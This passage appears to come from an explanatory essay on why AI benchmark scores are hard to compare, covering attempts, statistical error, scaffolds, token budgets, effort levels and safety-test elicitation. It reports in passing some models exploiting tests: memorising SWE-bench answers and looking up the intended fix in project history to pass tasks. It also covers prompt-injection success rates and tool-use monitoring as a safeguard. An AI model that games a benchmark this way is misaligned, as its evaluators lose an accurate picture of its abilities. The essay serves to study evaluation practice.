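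These are the extremes. If a developer drops tasks only because they don't run properly on its computers, the dropped tasks may be no harder than the others, and the full score would be close to 80%. But by early 2026 the leading models' scores were so close that a difference much smaller than this range could change their order. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists that model at 80.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%, in a row labelled "single attempt". The gap between first and last is 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. A model that scored 80% on the 477-task subset could rank anywhere from clearly last to first among them on the full set.

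This mismatch would be easy to fix if developers published their result on every task. OpenAI's and Anthropic's subsets must share at least 466 tasks, and anyone could then calculate both scores on those tasks without rerunning either model.

### Single attempts, best attempts and votes

In a "single attempt" score, or pass@1, every attempt counts. A developer can run the whole set 25 times and average the 25 scores, and the result is still pass@1.

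Counting only the best of several attempts raises scores quickly. If a model solves a task on 30% of independent attempts, it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row, and so an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Users benefit only if they can tell which of the five attempts worked, and the benchmark's hidden checks aren't available outside the test.

Majority voting requires no such knowledge. The model answers several times and submits its most common answer. If at least three of five answers must be correct, a 30% chance of success per attempt falls to 16%, and a 70% chance rises to 84%. Voting therefore helps most on questions the model usually gets right. It can also help on questions the model usually gets wrong if the wrong answers are scattered. When no two wrong answers agree, two correct answers are enough to win, and the 30% question comes out right about 47%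 of the time. Voting suits mathematics problems with numerical answers but works badly for software repairs, because two correct repairs rarely match line for line.

Google DeepMind reported single and multiple attempts in separate rows in its results for Gemini 2.5. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini scored 83.0% on a single attempt. One rival scored 77.3% on a single attempt and 93.3% on multiple attempts, so it would look much better than Gemini, rather than worse, if a reader used its multiple-attempt score. "Multiple attempts" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a vote among the attempts or the best one.

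The 83% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. At a low temperature they resemble one another, so taking the best of five raises the score less. A tester who reports the best of five therefore has a reason to raise the temperature, even if that makes the average attempt slightly worse, while a tester who reports single attempts does not.

Anthropic's phrase "default sampling" discloses the setting only indirectly. An outsider can copy it by leaving the controls alone, provided the default hasn't changed. A control's highest setting doesn't always give the highest score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally reported that the model did best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, a test of running a business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to "high effort".

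### How much of a score is luck

The 500 tasks are a sample of all the repairs that OpenAI might have chosen, and another 500 would have given a somewhat different score. For a model that scores 80%, the usual measure of this uncertainty, the standard error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

By the usual rule of thumb, the model's score on a very large number of similar tasks has about a 95% chance of being within two standard errors of its measured score, or between roughly 76% and 84%. The models in Google DeepMind's table differed by 0.8 points, much less than the width of that range.

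Running a model more times on the same tasks removes only part of the error in its score. A model might always solve 350 of the 500 tasks, never solve 50, and solve each of the remaining 100 half the time. Its score would average 80% and vary by about 1 point either way from one run to the next. Averaging 5 runs reduces this variation to 0.45 points, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.2. But more runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks, so the total standard error falls only from 1.8 points with one run to 1.5 with 25.

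Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because an unusually easy selection of tasks tends to raise both scores. This is another reason to want results for each task. Without them, readers have to treat the errors in the two scores as independent and may miss real differences.

Smaller tests are much noisier. Vellum, a software company, reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests whether a model can carry out a scientific investigation using a command line. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its predecessor Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, close enough to Fable 5 that chance could easily explain the gap.

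Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 9 points above GPT-6 Astra on the same test. If each score had an independent standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points, and a 9-point lead would be good but not conclusive evidence of an improvement.

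Differences in setup don't always matter. Vellum notes that Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench-Science and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which used three trials per task and a different scaffold. The difference is well within the error, but nobody could have known that without running both.

### Why OpenAI gave up its own benchmark

Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults despite the screening in 2024.

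A model could make a correct repair and still fail some of these tasks. In 49 of them, the checks accepted only one way of writing the repair. The checks for one task required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 26 tasks, the checks covered work that was not in the description.

The other problem was that the answers were in the models' training data. The projects and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the project added in a later version. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions, and 15 turns of conversation to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce what they had memorized. All three reproduced some repairs or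 descriptions word for word, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

An interrogator that knows the answer might reveal it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had memorised some tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points memorisation added to their scores.

Later results suggest that it may have been a lot. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which means the model failed an average of only 25 tasks. Even if all 25 failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed the other 57. It may have memorised the repairs or become good at guessing what the checks required, and some of the tasks may have been more solvable than OpenAI's engineers thought. Standardising the number of trials or the tools would not have helped in any of these cases. Every developer could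 have run the benchmark identically and obtained comparable scores that were poor measures of programming ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. A comparison table by R&D World (2026) therefore has no Verified score for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 still included SWE-bench Verified in June, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, lists SWE-bench Pro and two other variants instead.

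### Same benchmark, different settings

The developers' newer reports describe their methods in more detail, but the methods still differ. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a command line, was a headline benchmark for all three developers in 2026. Anthropic ran it in a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, according to Agentpedia. R&D World lists OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 as 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own scaffold. Google used the benchmark's default scaffold, Terminus 2, according to its notes on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google calculated its own models' scores and took other companies' scores from the public leaderboard.

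Readers of these reports can see that the scores come from different scaffolds, but they still can't convert one score into another. Buyers of German film in 1930 couldn't even tell from a Scheiner number that testing methods differed. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Google DeepMind dealt with the problem by printing scores from different scaffolds in two rows. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% in the Codex scaffold but 64.7% in Terminus 2, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5%.

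An undisclosed setting is a different problem, because the reader can't tell whether there is a mismatch. An intermediate case is a setting that a developer names but outsiders cannot reproduce. Google averaged five runs of SWE-bench Pro in "an internal version" of its Antigravity scaffold, so another laboratory could match the number of runs but not the software. For OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a desktop computer, Google's notes give the screen resolution, the limit of 100 steps and the number of runs, with one attempt in each, so another laboratory could repeat much of the setup.

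A developer's practice can also vary between benchmarks. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google averaged four runs on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but made a single attempt at 222 programming-contest problems. This is sensible, since six problems give a very noisy score, but readers can't assume that the number of trials a developer used on one benchmark applies to its others.

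### When the model changes during the test

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has safeguards that detect risky subjects such as computer security. When they detect one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, can take over the task. This setting was new with Fable 5, so older reports had no reason to mention it.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus took over from Fable in 20.9% of Fable's trials, according to Digital Applied. Fable scored 84.3%, Mythos 88.0% and Opus 82.7%. If Opus had matched its overall score on the trials it took over, and Fable had matched Mythos on the rest, Fable would have scored about 86.9%. If Fable did match Mythos on the rest, its actual score implies a success rate of only about 70% on the trials that switched. Those tasks may have been harder, or changing models partway through may hurt performance.

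*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that on one coding test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic says its apps switch to the fallback model automatically, but its main interface for programmers does not by default. Two laboratories that reach "Claude Fable 5" in different ways could therefore get answers from different models.

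The use of a fallback model soon led to missing tasks again. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's caveat that Fable's leaderboard result left out nine tasks in which a fallback model had been used. Nine tasks would be 9% of a 100-task test but less than 1% of a 1,000-task test, so readers need the size of the test and, ideally, the nine results to judge how much the omission matters.

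Finding such details takes some work because the developers organise their documents differently. Anthropic's cards for Fable 5 and 5.1 include both coding scores and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) focuses on safety and dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI published its comparisons on professional work in the launch announcement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation, while Google has published its notes on general benchmarks in other files.

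A score's label can include a few of the test settings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic's model as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", which gives both the reasoning effort and the treatment of risky subjects. The label is clumsy, but someone who copies the score into another table is likely to copy the most important conditions with it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens during the firm's set of tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and took about 44 minutes per task.

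## Experiments that vary the token budget and the scaffold

To find out how much of the gap between two developers' scores comes from their setups, a tester has to change one setting and hold the others fixed. In 2026, one study did this with the token budget and another did it with the scaffold.

Their results also bear on whether readers could convert scores from one setup to another. The additive exposure system let photographers trade a stop of shutter time for a stop of aperture on any film. If token budgets and scaffolds worked the same way, each developer could keep its own, and a table of corrections would make the scores comparable.

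### When a correction can work

Suppose model A solves 40% of a set of tasks with a budget of one million tokens and 50% with ten million, while model B goes from 30% to 65% on the same tasks. The larger budget adds 10 points to A's score and 35 to B's, and nobody could know those figures without testing both models at both budgets. B also overtakes A. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the budget depends on the model.

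Some interactions are less serious because a change of scale can remove them. A model that already solves 95% of the tasks can't gain 10 points, so a larger budget can't add the same number of points to every score. The odds (successes divided by failures) are a fairer measure. If a larger budget tripled every model's odds, a model at 50% would rise to 75% and a model at 90% to about 96%, and one factor would convert both scores. In the example, though, A's odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and B's by 4.3. No other scale would help, because rescaling can't change which of two scores is higher.

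A's and B's curves cross, so the models don't differ the way films differ in speed. If B simply needed more tokens than A to do the same work, its curve would be A's shifted to the right, and one number could describe the shift. But a rising curve never crosses a copy of itself that has been shifted sideways.

### Six models with budgets of up to 30 million tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold, in which the model reasons, uses a tool if the task provides one, reads the result and repeats. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary, so the attempt could continue far beyond the amount of text a model can read at once.

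A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct (or, on a medical test with partial credit, how many points it had earned). In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. An attempt ended when the budget ran out, when the scaffold reported that the task was solved, or when another AI model judged that the answers had begun to repeat.

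An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The score at a given budget is therefore the share of attempts that produced a correct answer within that budget, and it never falls as the budget grows. This scoring rule is generous in the condition without feedback, because a user wouldn't know which answer to take. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro.

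The average gains from going beyond the usual budgets were very uneven:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
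| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the usual budget and the largest one. This adjustment matters for Terminal-Bench, where the gain looks small mainly because the largest budget was only slightly above the usual one. Some of the usual budgets are estimates, since Terminal-Bench limits time and SWE-bench Pro limits turns instead of tokens.

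On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains also varied between models by about as much as the average gain, so adding 12 points to every score would be a poor correction. But FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so some of that variation is probably chance.

### Where the curves flatten, and whether they cross

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens but had flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early and the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at five million tokens without feedback, but with feedback Claude Opus 4 was too. SWE-bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

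The analysis also uses two computer-security tests that the UK AI Security Institute had already run in much the same way. One has 71 challenges and allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten models tested on it were still improving at the limit. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with up to 100 million tokens, and three of the five models tested were still improving at the limit. The oldest and newest models had stopped improving, probably because the oldest got stuck and the newest had already completed most of what it could.

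McFadyen and colleagues don't report whether the models' ranking changed as the budget grew, but their summary statistics imply that it did. They compared each model's release date with the budget at which it first passed 5% and with its score at the largest budget. The six models form fifteen pairs. On FrontierMath, the newer model needed more tokens to pass 5% in five pairs but scored higher at the full budget in fourteen. So in at least four pairs, the older model led at some small budget and trailed at the largest. The same reasoning gives at least three such pairs on Terminal-Bench and two on Humanity's Last Exam.

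These reversals happened near the bottom of the curves, where a few successes can decide the order. On FrontierMath, 5% is about six successful attempts, so chance could account for some of the reversals. Above that level the curves tended to spread apart. Newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the security challenges, although there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks for which the study reports it. A test with a small budget would therefore usually put the models in the right order but understate the newer ones' lead.

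### Ten short attempts or one long one

Evaluators who set a token budget also have to specify how the model may use the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised the success rate by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-bench Pro, the gain was 16 points with this feedback and 13 without it.

A tester can also divide the same token budget among several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Averaged over the six models, dividing the budget raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-bench Pro. It lowered the score for the three newest models on FrontierMath.

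So testers can't trade the number of attempts against the tokens in each attempt the way photographers trade light against time. Whether more attempts or longer ones work better depends on the benchmark, and sometimes on the model.

### The same models in three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for searching the web, reading files and similar work. Each model had three attempts at each question in each scaffold, which makes 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. The study used no extra reasoning for any model and registered its predictions before collecting data. The scaffolds were:

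- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- planner-actor-rater, in which the model takes turns writing a plan, carrying it out and checking the result
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan once and then follows it

On the 86 harder questions, the success rates were as follows, leaving out attempts that failed because of a fault in how the software handled an error message from Anthropic's service:

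| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus's score varied by 28 points across scaffolds, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. GPT-5.5 scored highest in ReAct, Opus in planner-actor-rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. Each of the three companies could have used this table to advertise its model as the best, much as the makers of Davis and Neeland's plates could have chosen between sensitivity indices.

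The winners are less certain than they appear in the table. If the technical failures count as wrong answers instead of being left out, Opus drops to 70% in planner-actor-rater and GPT-5.5 wins there too. Counting them as wrong penalizes the models for a fault unrelated to their ability, but leaving them out may remove some of the harder attempts, because the fault occurred when the software had removed earlier web pages from a long attempt. Many of the leads are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is roughly 8 points either way for a typical entry.

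The interaction itself is much better established. A test on the odds of success, which avoids the problem of scores near 100%, rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds affect all five models equally. The probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference was below one in ten thousand, regardless of how the study treated the technical failures.

In ReAct, models had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and no text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds, one with a rater and one without, had identical tools, but Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater and Gemini scored 11 points lower. Both differences are much larger than chance would explain, and a correction that suited one model would make the other's score worse.

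The study's prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus's gap on the easier questions may have been small because it had little room to improve, so it would be risky to assume that the scaffold will stop mattering as models get better.

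### How often a scaffold changes the order

Two planning scaffolds and five models are a small sample. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 existing runs on nine agent benchmarks. The runs covered 13 scaffolds and 54 models in total, counting the same model at two effort levels as two models.

Their method separates the variation in the results into parts. If a scaffold raises every model equally, it changes the scores but cancels out of the ranking. If it helps some models more than others, it changes the ranking too. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

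M / (M + I/n)

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between the models, I is the variance due to the interaction between model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, for example, a test in one scaffold has a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks it includes, while a test in four scaffolds reaches 0.8.

To measure how much model rankings depend on the scaffold, Hardy and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely two scaffolds would agree on the same models and tasks. The figure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. Adding infinitely many tasks to Online-Mind2Web would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. But these estimates are rough because each benchmark had just two or three scaffolds, and the plausible range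 for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

Rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) were much more reliable, at 0.94 or higher on every benchmark. A company choosing between two finished products can therefore rely on such a ranking more than someone who wants to know which model is better.

Some evidence is more favourable to model rankings. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict, but the models' order stayed fairly stable. If many of the models were far apart in ability, their order would be expected to stay stable even if changing the scaffold affected some models much more than others. Developers usually compare models that are much closer in ability at a launch.

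### What an effort label means

Many models have a setting for how much they reason, with levels such as low, medium, high and max. Each developer decides what the levels do, although the setting looks like a shutter dial. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several mechanisms. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to a keyword, Qwen3 cuts off the reasoning when it reaches a limit, and Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded the problem's token budget.

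Some effort levels are identical to others despite having different names. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, Kimi K3 treats medium as high, GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high. A tester who set all three to "medium" would be running Kimi and GLM at their own high settings and only Gemini at medium.

Even for a single model, the same increase in reasoning effort can raise costs by different amounts on different benchmarks. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, going from low to extra-high multiplied the cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Across the models and benchmarks they tested, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna needed an average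 of 21.5 calls to solve tasks that took 5.4 calls at low effort, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high.

The effect on scores also varies. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can work out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Raising the effort from the lowest level to the highest took GPT-5.5 from 95.0% to 95.6% and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3%. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, but its odds of success also rose less, by 14% compared with 60% for GPT-5 Nano.

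In *Argo-Bench*, the ranking of two models depended on the effort level. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.6 points to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 18.3 at low effort, but 20.5 to Gemini's 26.2 at high effort. Each model's scores cover only the tasks it completed at all of its effort levels, so the two models' tasks may not match exactly.

Models sometimes seem to do worse at higher effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort, but failed eight it had solved. However, Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, models failed previously solved tasks at about the rate expected from chance.

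### Guessing rates at "max" and "high"

Artificial Analysis's published guessing rates show how this affects comparisons. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis says the main index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guessed on instead of declining, out of those it didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%.

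In fall 2026 the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Google's model may well be much better at admitting ignorance. Models can differ by this much, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. But the fall figures don't show how each model's rate changes with effort, so nobody can work out what Gemini's rate would be at a setting equivalent to the others' maximum, or whether such a setting exists.

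Comparing models only at "max" effort wouldn't solve the problem. On the firm's general index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score at maximum effort, but Astra generated 27,000 tokens per task and Fable generated 78,000. The label means the most effort that a particular developer offers, and that amount differs between developers.

McFadyen and colleagues had to deal with this in their own experiment. They ran Anthropic's models at extra-high and OpenAI's at high, and limited both to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, a shared limit that is more informative than either label.

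### Tokens, dollars or hours

Anyone can count tokens, and the count doesn't change when a company cuts its prices. But developers divide text into tokens differently, as *Artificial Effort* (2026) notes, so the same paragraph can use up more of one model's budget than another's. The amount of computation per token also varies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures cost in generated tokens, warns that token counts don't capture computation, energy or waiting time.

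A limit of a million tokens is also much tighter if it includes input than if it covers only what the model writes. An agent rereads its growing history at every call, so input can make up most of the total. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from low to extra-high effort on SWE-bench Pro tasks that it solved at every effort level, its average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost of its input rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

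A budget in dollars combines all the kinds of token and measures what a buyer cares about. A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower cost per correct answer. Claude Opus has a higher price per token than Claude Sonnet, but on the easier GAIA questions in ReAct, Opus cost $0.24 per correct answer and Sonnet $0.44, because Sonnet used more tokens and was right less often. However, the number of tokens a dollar budget buys changes whenever prices do, and discounts for reused text make costs harder to calculate. The GAIA study calculated its costs from token counts and published prices, and cautions that the actual bill would differ.

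Time is the easiest limit to explain and often matters to users. Sun and colleagues valued a user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost with GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench at every setting they compared. But under a time limit, a model's score also depends on the provider's computers. If a provider doubles the speed at which it serves a model, the model can do twice as much before the deadline, and its score may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

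No single unit works for every purpose, but testers can report several. If a report gives the input tokens, output tokens and running time of each attempt, readers can calculate the cost at current prices and see how a different limit might have affected the result. For a shared limit, total tokens seem the best choice, as long as the rule states what the total includes. Effort labels are the weakest option, but they are worth reporting because users set them.

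### A curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets within that range. For models A and B, a reader would see that A does better with one million tokens and B with ten million, and could choose the model that suits their budget. A curve of score against budget also shows whether a model was still improving when the test stopped. A single score of 50% could come from a model that had reached its limit or from one that ran out of tokens.

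Testing at several budgets can add little cost. A tester who runs every attempt to the largest budget and records when each one succeeded can calculate the scores at all the smaller budgets from the same runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did. This assumes that a model would work the same way under a smaller limit. An agent told that it has little time left might submit an early guess, so separate runs at a few of the smaller budgets would be a sensible check. The tester still has to pay for the largest budget, which at up to 100 million tokens per attempt will be too expensive for many.

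A rising curve doesn't prove greater ability, either. In the original version of SWE-bench Pro, a model could find the programmers' own fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. Part of the original gain from extra effort probably came from looking up answers, and reporting the curve accurately would not have removed that part.

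People also want one number to put in a table. Davis and Neeland's compromise for plates was to give values at three well-chosen development times, and a similar approach would suit token budgets. Scores at three budgets, each ten times the last, would fit in a table and would have shown the reversal between A and B. The budgets would have to differ between benchmarks, because HealthBench scores were flat by 16,000 tokens while Terminal-Bench scores were still rising at ten million.

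Token budgets have an order, so scores can be plotted as a curve, and a reader can estimate the score at five million tokens from the scores at three and ten million. Scaffolds have no such order, and a reader could not have predicted Gemini's 86% in planner-then-executor from its results in ReAct and planner-actor-rater. For claims about the underlying model, Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. With three budgets and three scaffolds, each model would have nine scores, and someone would still have to decide which scaffolds to include.

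## Safety tests under different conditions

Developers also run tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Token budgets and scaffolds affect these tests too, but a higher score isn't always better. The right conditions depend on what the tester wants to know.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. It is meant to find the model's maximum ability, so a poor scaffold or a small token budget makes the model look safer than it is. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or tells users what they want to hear. Its conditions should resemble those the model will face in ordinary use or under attack.

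One setup can rarely measure both a model's capabilities and its refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for capability tests at the highest settings, in the best available scaffolds, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. That version would be useless for measuring refusals. Suppose the ordinary version gets 100 questions about making a weapon, refuses 60 and answers 35 of the other 40 correctly. Its refusal rate is 60%. Its capability score is 35% if refusals count as failures and 95% if they count as successes, and someone who got around the refusals would get a score between the two.

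Behaviour tests also differ in how hostile their conditions are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's average success rate against malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attacks succeed independently, the chance of withstanding 100 of them is 2% at the first rate and 81% at the second. In another test, where attackers adapt to the model's answers, OpenAI gives credit only if the model withstands every attempt. This is the pass^k rule again, which suits settings where a single failure can cause harm.

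### Why a developer might want a low score

Film manufacturers had a reason to overstate speed, so a wary buyer could guess the direction of the error. AI developers have reasons to push some scores up and others down. A high score on a coding benchmark attracts customers, while a high score on a hacking test can lead to delays and expensive safeguards, even though the two tests require many of the same skills.

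Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a stricter standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies of this kind against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, partly because many commitments were vague. They also warn that competition could lead companies to put speed ahead of safety.

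A developer could get a low hacking score without falsifying anything. It could stop improving the scaffold for the hacking test while the score was still comfortably below the threshold, but keep improving the one for the coding benchmark. One way to check for this would be to compare how much effort went into each score.

Developers do sometimes publish results that go against their interests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Four weeks later, OpenAI released Astra as its first model at that level, with stronger protections that included monitoring whenever the model uses tools, at what the system card calls "significant compute cost". So developers don't always act on the incentive to under-elicit, but outsiders still can't tell from a low score how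 hard the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

### What a lower bound is worth

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model that breaks into a test network can do so in at least one setup, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt or tools. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the purpose of these tests is to find an upper bound. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can't do.

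UK AISI tries to bring the bound closer to the model's real limit by standardising how its teams search for a good setup. Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing serious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly and trying the prompting techniques that might help. Teams report their attempts in a shared format, including the unsuccessful ones. The institute doesn't prescribe one prompt or scaffold for every model, because elicitation methods often transfer badly between models and tasks.

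The film standard also includes a search, since the tester develops several strips and keeps the one with the prescribed contrast. The tester can stop once a strip has that contrast, but an elicitation team has no similar way to know whether a better prompt exists than the best one it has found.

Giving every model the same elicitation budget, such as two weeks of an engineer's time and a set number of tokens, wouldn't establish which model is more capable. Each result would be a valid lower bound on that model's capability, but one model might be close to its limit while another could do much better in a scaffold nobody has tried.

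They would answer a narrower question: what someone could get from each model with that much effort. The budget is less arbitrary if it corresponds to a particular kind of attacker. UK AISI considers how malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation. With a budget based on a lone criminal, tests could usefully compare how much help that criminal would get from each model. The budget would have to cover access as well as money, since anyone who can download a model can train it further, and OpenAI says in its framework that tests should allow for this. For a well-funded state, the tester's budget will probably be too small, and the result will remain a loose lower bound.

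Comparability matters here because some safety policies depend on comparing different companies' models, even though a developer compares each of its own models with a threshold. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

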